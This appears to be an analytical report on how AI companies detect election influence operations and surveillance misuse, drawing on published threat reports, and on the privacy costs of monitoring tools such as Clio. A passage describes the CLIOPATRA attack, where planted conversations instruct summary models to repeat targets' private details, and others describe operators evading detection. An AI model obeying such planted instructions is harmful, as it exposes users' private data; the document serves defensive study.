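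Other operations go undetected because much of their work doesn't look political. One Russian operation, for example, used a model mostly to write internal reports. Providers miss more of this work if they check only conversations labeled as political. If 40% of an operation's rule-breaking conversations get that label and the election classifier flags 95% of those, the provider detects only 38% of the operation's rule-breaking conversations.

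A surge in queries can also hide misuse. It uses up reviewers' time and makes an operator's heavy use look normal, since sudden interest in a candidate is expected during a debate. Some operators may create false alarms on purpose. Political campaigns have long tried to make their candidates trend on Twitter because they know journalists watch the rankings. Similarly, an operator who knew that a provider watched for identical prompts could post a template on a popular forum, wait for hundreds of strangers to copy it, and run the actual operation with different wording.

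### Setting the threshold

A provider can reduce its false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but it will then miss more violations. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If F is the cost of acting against a legitimate user, M is the cost of failing to act against misuse and p is the probability that an alert is correct, acting is worthwhile when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

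The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. A mistaken review takes a few minutes of staff time and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy. If missing a violation is 100 times as bad as a mistaken review, the provider should review any alert with more than about a 1% chance of being correct, which includes the average alert during the surge. A mistaken ban does more harm. If it is four times as bad as leaving a violator active for another day, the provider should ban an account only when it is more than 80% sure. A warning or usage limit harms a legitimate user less than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it.

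The amount of ordinary use matters as well. Suppose the provider can choose between two settings of the same classifier. The loose one is the setting from the earlier example, and the strict one flags 70% of violations and 0.1% of legitimate conversations:

| | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 392 | 372 | 274 |
| False alarms, normal use | 996 | 100 |
| False alarms, ordinary use up tenfold | 9,961 | 996 |
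| Precision, normal use | 27% | 73% |
| Precision, ordinary use up tenfold | 3.6% | 22% |

The strict setting misses 98 more violations than the loose one. For each extra miss, it avoids about nine false alarms in normal conditions (896 in total) and about 91 during the surge. If the provider considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it should use the loose setting normally and the strict one during the surge.

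A missed operation may do more harm just before a vote. Election officials can correct a false voting date that circulates in September, but one that circulates the night before the vote may keep people at home before anyone notices. If a miss normally does as much harm as 20 false alarms, and ten times more that night, it outweighs up to 200 false alarms, and the provider should keep the loose alert setting and find more reviewers. A wrongful ban also does a campaign more harm that night, so the provider might review alerts more readily but still require strong evidence before closing an account.

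Different kinds of misuse justify different thresholds. A provider that suspects an account of writing fake comments can often wait a day for more evidence, because each comment does little harm. A request to identify a protester may need a review within minutes even if the chance of misuse is only 2%, since nobody can undo the harm once the police or a violent group has the name.

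## How the political operations in published threat reports were found

AI companies publish threat reports on some of the misuse they stop, explaining who ran an operation, how they used the model and how far their material spread. Between February and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of 18 covert influence operations. In the reports up to September, the companies never attribute a discovery to a rise in query volume, and press coverage of the two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October doesn't mention one either. But the companies explained little or nothing about how they first noticed most of the 18, so a volume alarm could have played an undisclosed part.

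Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution. In Category One, the material stays within one community on one platform. In Category Three, it spreads across several platforms and may reach some real audiences, and in Category Four it gets into mainstream media.

### OpenAI's cases

The widest-reaching operation that OpenAI had found by October 2026 used ChatGPT mainly for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented leader of the Social Research Center, a Latin American think tank that Russian operators controlled. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operators recruited local people to do the think tank's research, apparently without telling them who they were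 working for. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less to make fake material. An alert triggered by rising political traffic would probably have missed most of this activity.

The same group also exploited anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026 by releasing a fake audio clip of an employee at the state water company. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the voice claimed the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz, and that the government had to issue a denial. If people in La Paz then asked chatbots about their water supply, the rise in query volume would have come from people the clip had frightened, not from the people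 who made it.

OpenAI rated this operation a 5, mainly because of a hoax in Peru. The operators wrote that they had posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

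The second October case, an Iranian operation that OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT for the propaganda itself. The operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. NPR noted that one outlet, Middle East Monitor, had run at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. According to an AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the network posted more after the war began. That would be a rise in published material, though, and the coverage doesn't connect it with the operation's discovery. Drafting 100 articles also takes few requests compared with the number that real reporters and worried readers would send a chatbot during a war.

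In August, OpenAI reported on the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting its website and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) states that the case began as an investigation into AI-generated social media posts but does not explain what prompted that investigation. Most of the institute's output did not involve ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

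OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as ordinary Americans and wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other criticised US technology policy and tariffs around the time President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. OpenAI called this timing notable and used it to interpret the campaign's motives, but didn't suggest that it led to the discovery.

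Query volume can fall just as an operation begins. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the user sent nothing more until the end of the month, when they asked it to polish a status report. The status report indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT while the account was quiet.

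The status reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI had banned one account, so the number of accounts a provider finds can be a very poor guide to the size of the operation.

The table compares these cases with the three other influence operations in the February report. Its information on the accounts and the trigger in the October cases comes from press coverage.

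| Operation | ChatGPT accounts | Use of the model | Stated trigger | Political event | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark", Russian (October) | Not in press coverage | Mostly internal reports | Not in press coverage | Protests in Bolivia, May 2026 | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iranian (October) | Not in press coverage | Articles by fake journalists | Not in press coverage | US–Iran war, 2026 | 4 |
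| International Burke Institute, Russian (August) | Not disclosed | Posts promoting a false institute | Investigation into AI-generated posts | None specific | Low 3 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", Chinese (June) | Not disclosed | Comments and images on energy prices | Not disclosed | US data centre debate | 1 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese (June) | Not disclosed | Comments, cartoons, work reports | Not disclosed | US tariff announcement | 1 |
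| "Cyber special operations", Chinese (February) | 1 | Status reports; a plan the model refused | Not disclosed | Takaichi's rise to prime minister | Few views for the posts against her |
| "Trolling Stone", several countries (February) | Not disclosed | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | Not disclosed | His arrest in Argentina | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", Russian (February) | 1 | Articles and posts about Africa | Lead from Meta | None specific | Low 4 |
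| "Fish Food", Russian (February) | Not disclosed | Posts, comments, campaign proposals | Not disclosed | Proposed election interference in Africa | High 3 |

### Anthropic's influence cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives more detail about numbers of accounts. It covers nine influence operations among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

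| Operation | Claude accounts | Use of the model | Stated trigger | Political event | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | 1 | Radio scripts, staff contracts, forged documents | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | None specific | 4 |
| French advertising agency | 1 | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Investigations in the region | Conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo | 2 |
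| Turkish technology company | 1 | Voter targeting and fake accounts in Malaysia | Internal detections | None specific | 2 |
| Staff and contractors for Russian state media | 4 | News editing, translation and captions | Internal detections | Moldovan election, September 2025 | No category given; some text aired |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | 3 | Campaign plans, manuals, personas | Internal investigations | War with the US and Israel, 2026 | 3 |
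| One operator in Bangladesh | 29 | Batches of fake news | Internal investigations | Aftermath of the 2024 uprising | 3 |
| Iranian opposition group MEK | Not disclosed | Impersonation, profiles, videos | Internal investigations | None specific | 2 |
| One operator in Kenya | 1 | Batches of 50 tweets | Tip from OpenAI | Electricity price decision; 2027 election | 1 |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | 1 | UN testimony, dossiers, false reports | Internal investigations | War in Sudan | 3 |

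Five of the nine operations each used a single Claude account, and their networks were outside Claude. The French agency had about 70 websites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X, while the Malaysian platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. Software that looks for coordination between Claude accounts would have found none in these five cases. A report on everything one account has done, like those from Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation tool, is better suited to such operations.

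The operation in Bangladesh used 29 accounts, but its traffic was small. A program requested content in batches of 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 prompts for making images. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches. If these were spread evenly, each account requested three or four. Neither the total nor any one account's use would have stood out in a country's traffic, but an investigator who had seen one batch would have easily recognised the others because they all had the same format.

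The number of requests can greatly understate the amount of propaganda, particularly when one request produces many posts. In Kenya, one batch contained 50 tweets, so an operator could produce 1,000 tweets with 20 requests. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If Claude had produced them all over six months, it would have written about 50 articles a day, equal to 0.1% of the 50,000 daily election conversations in the earlier Election Day example.

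Before Moldova's election on 28 September 2025, a former chief editor of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread defamatory claims about the country's president. The report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the company stopped this one at least two months after the election. The operation may have been hard to detect even around a scheduled vote in a small country, because the editor was doing ordinary newsroom work and other newsrooms covering Moldova would have been busy too.

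The terms "internal detections" and "internal investigations" could cover almost any method, including a volume alarm. Anthropic wrote in the report that operators use AI to plan a campaign, choose its targets and write the material, and that it trains its systems to detect signals from such tasks. This suggests that detection relies more on the content of requests than on their number. After several of the investigations, the company also built detectors for an operation's "behavioral signatures", which suggests that finding one operation often helps it find others.

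### Surveillance and war

Anthropic does not say what led it to discover the surveillance operations in the same report, some of which involved protests. Three accounts linked to Chinese police and state security bodies monitored petitioners at home and activists abroad, and one local bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. That request would add only one conversation to the day's total, and a person planning to join the march might ask for the same details. The bureau's other work, such as daily briefings on dissidents, made its purpose much clearer.

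Other operations sent requests at a steady rate, which would become part of the baseline for normal use. A Chinese contractor, for example, used Claude to turn between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials, with each item scored by political sensitivity. Monitoring for changes in volume would flag such an account only on the day it started.

In Mali, the work looked like software development. One subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. One component could produce a dossier on any phone number, and the subscriber had the court-order requirement removed from it. Anthropic banned the account, but the system kept working because it ran on local models. Even a correct alert would have come too late unless it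 arrived while the subscriber was still building the system.

Both companies' reports cover the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel. OpenAI found the fake journalists, and Anthropic found an Iranian state propaganda account that attributed false claims about the war to American research institutes such as the RAND Corporation. Another Iran-linked account compiled handbooks for tracking US naval forces from public photographs, transponder data and satellite imagery queries. Journalists and hobbyists also track warships from public data, and more of them do so during a war. The handbooks' targeting recommendations and the account's work on a mass-surveillance platform for the Iranian state were far stronger evidence of misuse than an interest in ships.

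### From one lead to a network

Most public detail is about what happened after the first lead. In the "No Bell" case, Meta told OpenAI about a suspicious operation. OpenAI then found a ChatGPT account producing articles and posts about African politics. The user wrote mainly in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions that they said came from their manager.

Investigators then searched for the text online. They found the posts on Facebook pages posing as African news outlets and the articles on real news sites. Many of the articles were published under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD holder from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library. His photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. One article on a Ghanaian site contained a garbled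 sentence where someone had removed a dash from ChatGPT's version, probably to make the text look less like AI writing.

#### Outside tips

At least three of the 18 investigations began with tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. OpenAI shared the tip that led to the Kenyan account after dealing with a repeat offender on its own service. Outside politics, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp prompted an investigation into a scam centre in Cambodia.

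A published report can also serve as a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that after Anthropic described an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI realised the same actor had run an operation that OpenAI had stopped the year before. Neither company could have made that connection by measuring traffic on its own service.

#### The operators' own documents

People running influence operations ask chatbots for help with administrative work, and these requests often reveal who they are. In the "Dark Clark" case, discussions of pay, hiring and dismissals convinced OpenAI that the Russian group was running the think tank, not just observing it. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their identities but repeatedly named their institutions, locations and jobs in conversation. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence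 at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that this had helped get them caught.

Such documents are less reliable as evidence that an operation succeeded. Operators have a reason to exaggerate when they write to their superiors or clients, and OpenAI found that the Russian group had taken credit for events it hadn't caused. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views or likes for one official's account, but those figures came from the operators' software and Anthropic couldn't verify them.

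#### Matching posts

Investigators trace where generated text was posted by searching for exact or nearly exact copies. In the "Fish Food" case, an operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets in response to one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. Their reach depended far more on the account than on the text. One tweet, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57.

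A match shows that text from the model appeared in public, but not who controls the account that posted it. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the "Fish Food" comments reached the accounts that posted them, which also posted material from other sources. Investigators therefore look for other links. In the tariff case, X accounts from two apparently separate campaigns quoted the same post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting it looked fake, were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

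The search can also start from a distinctive phrase. A status report in the Takaichi case mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI found the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. One X account using it had earlier insulted a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. OpenAI's June report also described harassment of Teacher Li, and Anthropic found Chinese security bodies monitoring his account. Since many Chinese agencies watch him, the shared target suggests similar priorities but doesn't prove that one group ran all these operations.

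#### Shared infrastructure

Infrastructure provided the strongest links in the French agency's case. The company registered its website domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted about 70 sites behind a single deployment, which tied them all to one Claude account. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. This burst of publishing would have been visible on the public web even to someone with no access to Claude's records.

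Anthropic's ban came in December at the earliest, at least 11 weeks after that burst. The company called the disruption early because the sites had attracted little genuine engagement, though they had published thousands of articles.

In one operation, people working for the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, didn't share account infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination. Anthropic connected them through an AI agent platform they all used, the instructions stored on it and a playbook that every workspace followed. At least four of them worked for the group's official media. A provider that linked accounts only by payment card, network address or timing would probably have missed this operation.

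### What a cloud company can see

An AI developer sees an operation's requests to its model, while a cloud company may see where the operation keeps its files, runs its websites and sends its email. The Bangladeshi operator stored his videos in a Google Drive folder and used a script to schedule uploads to YouTube, which Google also owns. He probably gave the image prompts Claude wrote to another company's model, because Claude couldn't make pictures. Google's records could have included the finished videos and their release schedule, and Anthropic's included the instructions for writing the stories, but neither company's records alone would have covered the whole operation.

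The "No Bell" user also split work between competing models, using ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini and to edit a picture that Gemini had apparently made. In the French agency's case, a company hosting the websites could have noticed, even without seeing any prompts, that 70 supposedly independent newsrooms shared one deployment.

A cloud company can also see some attacks from the victims' side. Anthropic found Russian spies using Claude to steal access to the Microsoft 365 accounts of diplomats and officials, and to redirect guests' traffic on hotel Wi-Fi networks. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on the hotel method, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Because Microsoft runs the email service, it can look for suspicious sign-ins and unusually large downloads from mailboxes. Anthropic saw the attackers building their tools, which might reveal a plan before they stole any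 email.

Information from other companies has helped AI developers before. In August 2024 Microsoft publicly identified STORM-2035, an Iranian operation aimed at the US election, and OpenAI used that information to find and ban a group of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) lists the operation as "recidivist", meaning its operators had come back.

Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, follows campaigns across many websites and platforms. It had documented a Chinese network's attacks in 2022 on companies that wanted to mine or process rare earths outside China. OpenAI compared those attacks with the false claims, made in the tariff case, that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. The comparison helped OpenAI explain why a state might target a private company, but it didn't show that the same people were responsible.

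A cloud company can't read prompts that its customers send to a model on another company's servers, and it learns little from hosting a website about whether the site's journalists are real people. To connect its records with the other company's, investigators need something that appears in both, such as a domain name, an email address or a passage of text.

### The reports as evidence

The reports are good evidence that these operations existed. Many include domain names, account handles and published posts that outsiders can check, and some outsiders have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* pointed out that UNICEF had denied being a partner of the Burke Institute, whose website listed it as one. Anthropic's findings about a surveillance vendor also matched a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described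 in 2023.

The reports are much weaker evidence about detection. Of the 16 operations in the reports from February to September, three began with a named tip. OpenAI gave a vague starting point for one and none for five, and Anthropic described the other seven only as the result of its own detections or investigations. Even if half of all discoveries began with a volume alarm and the companies chose at random which triggers to disclose, there would be a one in eight chance that none of the three fully disclosed triggers involved volume.

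Tips are probably overrepresented among the triggers that companies disclose. A company that receives a tip has good reason to thank the partner who sent it, and doing so reveals nothing about the company's own detectors.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. OpenAI's selection appears to lean the same way. According to Johnson, most campaigns that OpenAI tracks rate no higher than Category 1 or 2 on the Breakout Scale. But of the six operations that OpenAI's February, June and August reports rated, four reached Category 3 or 4. If Johnson is right, a reader who took the reports as a representative sample would overestimate how far such operations usually spread.

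A company's interests can also affect which campaigns it publicises. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI was raising money to build data centres when it exposed a foreign campaign against them, so it wasn't a neutral party. OpenAI didn't claim that foreign propaganda was driving Americans' opposition to data centres, and it described the campaign's reach as minimal. Its report may be entirely accurate, but a company might be less eager to publicise a campaign that supported its plans.

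Careless operators are probably also overrepresented in the reports. Many of them told the model where they worked, uploaded internal documents or reused the same instructions hundreds of times. An operator who uploaded no internal documents and asked only for short translations would leave much less evidence. The reports can't include operations that the companies missed, so the habits they describe may be more typical of operators who get caught than of operators in general.

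#### Why companies keep their methods secret

Anthropic withholds Clio's cluster numbers so that operators can't use them to avoid detection. The same argument applies to a volume threshold, because operators who knew that an alarm went off at 120 requests an hour could stop at 110.

The threat reports contain evidence that operators would use such information. The data centre group uploaded an analysis of how Facebook detects coordination. It recommended having backup accounts and keeping the activity of different accounts separate. The Bangladeshi operator rotated his accounts to avoid limits and detection, and the Malaysian platform made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them. In Anthropic's espionage case, the attackers' AI agents checked whether security products recognised their malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did.

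Secrecy can also hide the fact that a method doesn't work, since a company whose volume alarms had never found an operation could cite the same reason for secrecy as one whose alarms worked well. A yearly count of investigations that began with tips, classifiers, clusters or volume alarms would show how often each method is the starting point, which individual cases don't show. Most operators would learn little from the count if the company left out the thresholds.

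A company could also report how often its own systems had already flagged an account when an outside tip arrived. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether its systems had already flagged the accounts in Kenya or the Central African Republic. If companies published this figure, outsiders could use the two-source comparison described earlier to estimate the share of operations that companies miss.

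## Privacy costs and ways to limit them

To find the few people who misuse a chatbot during an election, a provider has to process the conversations of everyone else who discusses the election. How much privacy those people lose depends on who reads their conversations and whether the reader can tell who wrote them.

| Level of intrusion | What becomes visible | Election example |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Counts and shares, to anyone | 0.51% of US conversations concern elections |
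| Staff viewing clusters | Titles, descriptions and sizes of groups of conversations | "Write comments opposing a school bond" |
| Staff opening an identified account | Prompts, answers, name, payment details | One organiser's plans for a march |

Much of the monitoring described so far can stay at the first level. A baseline needs only hourly totals by topic and country, so the provider can count the conversations and then discard the account IDs. Investigating coordinated accounts requires more access, because someone eventually has to examine the accounts to find out whether they belong to a propagandist or a tenants' union.

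### Clio's four layers

Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection that separate Anthropic's staff from the conversations when the company uses Clio for research. First, Claude summarises each conversation, under instructions to omit private information. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Claude describes each remaining cluster, again under instructions to omit private information. Finally, a model audits the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information. "Private" here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* adds that employees have no access to raw conversations when Clio is used for research.

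To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate material from 5,000 conversations on a five-point scale. A score of 1 meant that the text could identify an individual, 2 meant that it could identify a specific organisation or community, and 5 meant that it could identify nobody. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of Claude's summaries of them. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

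This is a good result from a small test. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 descriptions, and finding no failures among 50 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The paper's list of experiments gives the sample as 25,000, which would lower that limit to about 1.2%. The test used the same kind of auditor as the fourth layer, so it would have missed any private detail that the auditor tends to overlook. The researchers had checked the auditor on 1,237 examples, about half with invented private information added, and it classified 98% correctly.

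In 2026 Anthropic had a privacy group at Imperial College London test the system's output. The group had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the clusters from three research studies. It couldn't identify any user, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic responded that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

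### The safety exception

Anthropic's safety runs keep small clusters and also skip the audit. The company keeps small clusters for a practical reason: a minimum size hides small groups of propagandists as effectively as small groups of patients. The operator in Bangladesh, for instance, used 29 Claude accounts to request about 100 batches of fake news. Even if a sample had caught every batch and Clio had put them all in one cluster, that cluster would have met a minimum of 50 conversations but not a minimum of 50 accounts. A 50-account minimum would have removed all eight influence operations for which Anthropic's September report gave a number of accounts, unless ordinary users had filled out their clusters. Those users' requests might then have dominated the description.

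The authorised staff who can trace these results to accounts can also open example conversations from a cluster. Anthropic excludes some customers from the runs, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. A research run can also lead to a safety investigation. When outside researchers found violations of Anthropic's rules in their studies, Anthropic passed the aggregated results, which contain no conversations, to its Safeguards team.

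The exception covers far more people than the few whom staff investigate. If Anthropic had applied the broad filter from its 2024 election run to the September 2026 sample, the filter might have let through all 14,375 conversations that touched on politics, or 2,875 for each of the five that broke the election rules. Staff wouldn't have read most of them, but a summary of each would have been stored in a system that could trace it to the user. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many conversations staff opened in 2024.

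### Extracting secrets from summaries

Research runs keep all four layers, but a determined attacker may still get past them. *CLIOPATRA* tested an attack in which someone plants conversations that closely resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted conversations also contain instructions for the summary-writing models to repeat the target's private details.

The study tested an attack on a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. It mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, and the attacker tried to learn the diseases of 100 targets, knowing each target's age, gender and one symptom. An educated guess from those facts was right 22% of the time, compared with 39% for the attack when Claude models ran the system. A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer only when it found a clear match. It named a disease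 for 17 of the 100 targets and was correct every time. With another company's models, it succeeded for about 65.

In this test, the auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the attack extracted diseases, across four families of models. It gave more than half of them a perfect privacy score, on the grounds that ages, genders and common illnesses identify nobody. But details that may be harmless alone can together point to one person. Political details could combine in the same way, although the study didn't test political conversations. For example, a description that mentioned a teacher in her fifties, a strike and a minority language might be enough to identify her to someone who already suspected her.

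Larger samples made the attack much less effective. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version worked on 26% of targets in a set of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a set of 10,000 and 2% in a set of 100,000.

Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical. It announces the sampling period only after a study, and the planted text would have to be selected in a random sample and then pass automated and human review. *CLIOPATRA* replies that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that hostile groups already send AI providers enormous numbers of requests.

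A rough calculation supports both sides. Suppose a study samples 250,000 of a week's seven million conversations, or one in 28. An attacker who needed 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to send about 1,400, which is easy for a network of fake accounts. But there would be only a 3.6% chance that the sample included the target's own conversation. If the attack worked 2% of the time when it did, the chance of learning a particular activist's secret would be less than one in 1,000. A security service with a list of 1,000 activists might still learn something about one of them, but it would have to send 1.4 million planted conversations.

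Other providers' research systems may have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's system sorts conversations into fixed categories, which can reveal less than free text, and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. *CLIOPATRA* argues that an attacker's fake accounts could make up most of those 100 users, but doesn't test this.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker already knows. The definition in *Urania* compares two datasets that differ by a single record. For any possible result, a differentially private method must satisfy:

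probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result can depend on any one record. The second term, δ, is a very small allowance for failure, and for a simple count it can be zero. The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise, with large amounts less likely than small ones:

probability of adding x, proportional to e^(−ε|x|)

The standard deviation of this noise is about 1.4/ε when ε is small. The table applies it to the two counts from Anthropic's September sample, 1,275 election conversations and five violations, on the assumption that each person adds at most one to each count:

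| ε | Most that one person can change a result's probability | Standard deviation of the noise | Where at least 95% of published figures fall, true count 1,275 | The same, true count 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.4 | 1,272 to 1,278 | 2 to 8 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 14 | 1,245 to 1,305 | −25 to 35 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 times | 141 | 975 to 1,575 | −295 to 305 |

With ε at 0.1, the noise barely alters the election total but swamps the count of violations. If violations doubled from five to ten, the published figure would fall more than a third of the time. Differential privacy therefore suits a provider that wants to tell the public how many people asked about an election. A misuse team would need the true count, which it can use if only the published figures need protection.

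The amount of noise needed depends heavily on the assumption that each person counts once. Anthropic counts conversations, so hiding a voter who had ten would take ten times as much noise, which moves the provider from the second row of the table to the third. The provider could avoid this by counting each person only once, but the figure would then measure people instead of conversations.

Repeated publication also weakens the protection. Under the basic rule, the values of ε add up, so 60 daily figures at 0.1 give a total of 6 for someone who appears in all of them, whose data could then change a result's probability by a factor of about 400. To keep the total at 0.1, the provider would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 850 to each day's count. More refined accounting methods reduce the noise needed, but a live public chart during a crisis will still weaken privacy more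 than one figure published afterwards.

### Formally private versions of Clio

Written summaries are harder to protect than counts. *Urania*, from Google, adds noise when it finds clusters of conversations and again when it measures their sizes, and it skips clusters that appear too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. *Urania* adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model describes each cluster using the most common keywords. This second model never sees the conversations, so instructions planted in them can't reach it.

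When *CLIOPATRA* attacked a version of this system with Claude models, the attack's confident answers were right 48% of the time at an ε of 25, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, the attack was right 65% of the time. An ε of 25 is a very weak formal guarantee, so the design seems to protect people better than the guarantee suggests.

The protection reduces detail. With the weakest privacy setting, *Urania* covered 72% of the topics that a version of Clio without noise found. With the strictest, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of at least 4, far above the 0.1 in the table. A small influence operation would probably be among the first things to disappear. A new crisis could also be a problem because the fixed list may lack its names and slogans. *Urania* leaves updating the list as events unfold to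 future work.

Google has nevertheless used the method on real prompts. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applied it to conversations about making and editing images, often of users' families.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that tries to recover some of the lost detail. The system starts from a list of questions that analysts want answered, works out which attributes the questions require, and sorts conversations into categories for each attribute. It finds some categories in the data, subject to a noisy minimum count, and a model proposes others from general knowledge. The system then publishes an artificial table whose rows do not correspond to real conversations but which preserves approximate relationships, such as the one between language and topic. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without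 further loss of privacy. On WildChat, the system's accuracy on questions with definite answers was an average of 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

The categories that come from general knowledge are the useful part for election monitoring. A model could generate the category "fake local news site" even if too few conversations mentioned one for the category to pass the minimum. The count in that category would still be noisy, and because the rows are artificial, an investigator couldn't use them to find an account.

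### Small communities and geography

A statistic can harm a community without identifying anyone in it. Suppose a provider reports that 300 conversations in a minority language asked how to leave a country after a crackdown. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 14 would barely change that number, because differential privacy hides individuals, not the group they belong to. The police would learn that people were planning to flee, and roughly how many. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk to group privacy but consider it unlikely with Clio.

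Anthropic's standards for sharing data with researchers now explicitly cover privacy risks to small groups, such as revealing something sensitive about the members of one recognisable local religious congregation. The acceptable group size depends on the subject. Anthropic is much less concerned about narrowing a cluster to 20 people who like swimming than to 20 people who want advice on ending a relationship. By that reasoning, a cluster about joining a banned protest should have a much higher minimum size than one about polling hours.

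In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio did not support analysis by geography, which they offered as another safeguard against misuse of the system. That no longer describes what Anthropic publishes. Its September and Election Day figures cover only the United States. Those figures might be consistent with the 2024 statement, because selecting American conversations before a run isn't quite the same as comparing places within the run. The state-by-state data behind *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* are harder to reconcile with the statement, unless Anthropic produced them with a separate tool.

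State totals in a country of more than 300 million people put few individuals at risk, and Anthropic withholds figures for states with too few conversations. Such totals would be more dangerous for a small country or a town. Clio's original design also allowed comparisons by language, which can reveal location almost as well. For example, most conversations in Georgian about a protest probably come from Georgia or concern it.

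### Government demands for data

Governments have sought records about protesters from internet companies before. In 2017 the US Justice Department served a warrant on DreamHost, a web hosting company, for data on a site that helped organise protests against Donald Trump's inauguration. DreamHost said the warrant covered 1.3 million visitor IP addresses. It objected in court, and prosecutors dropped the request for visitor logs.

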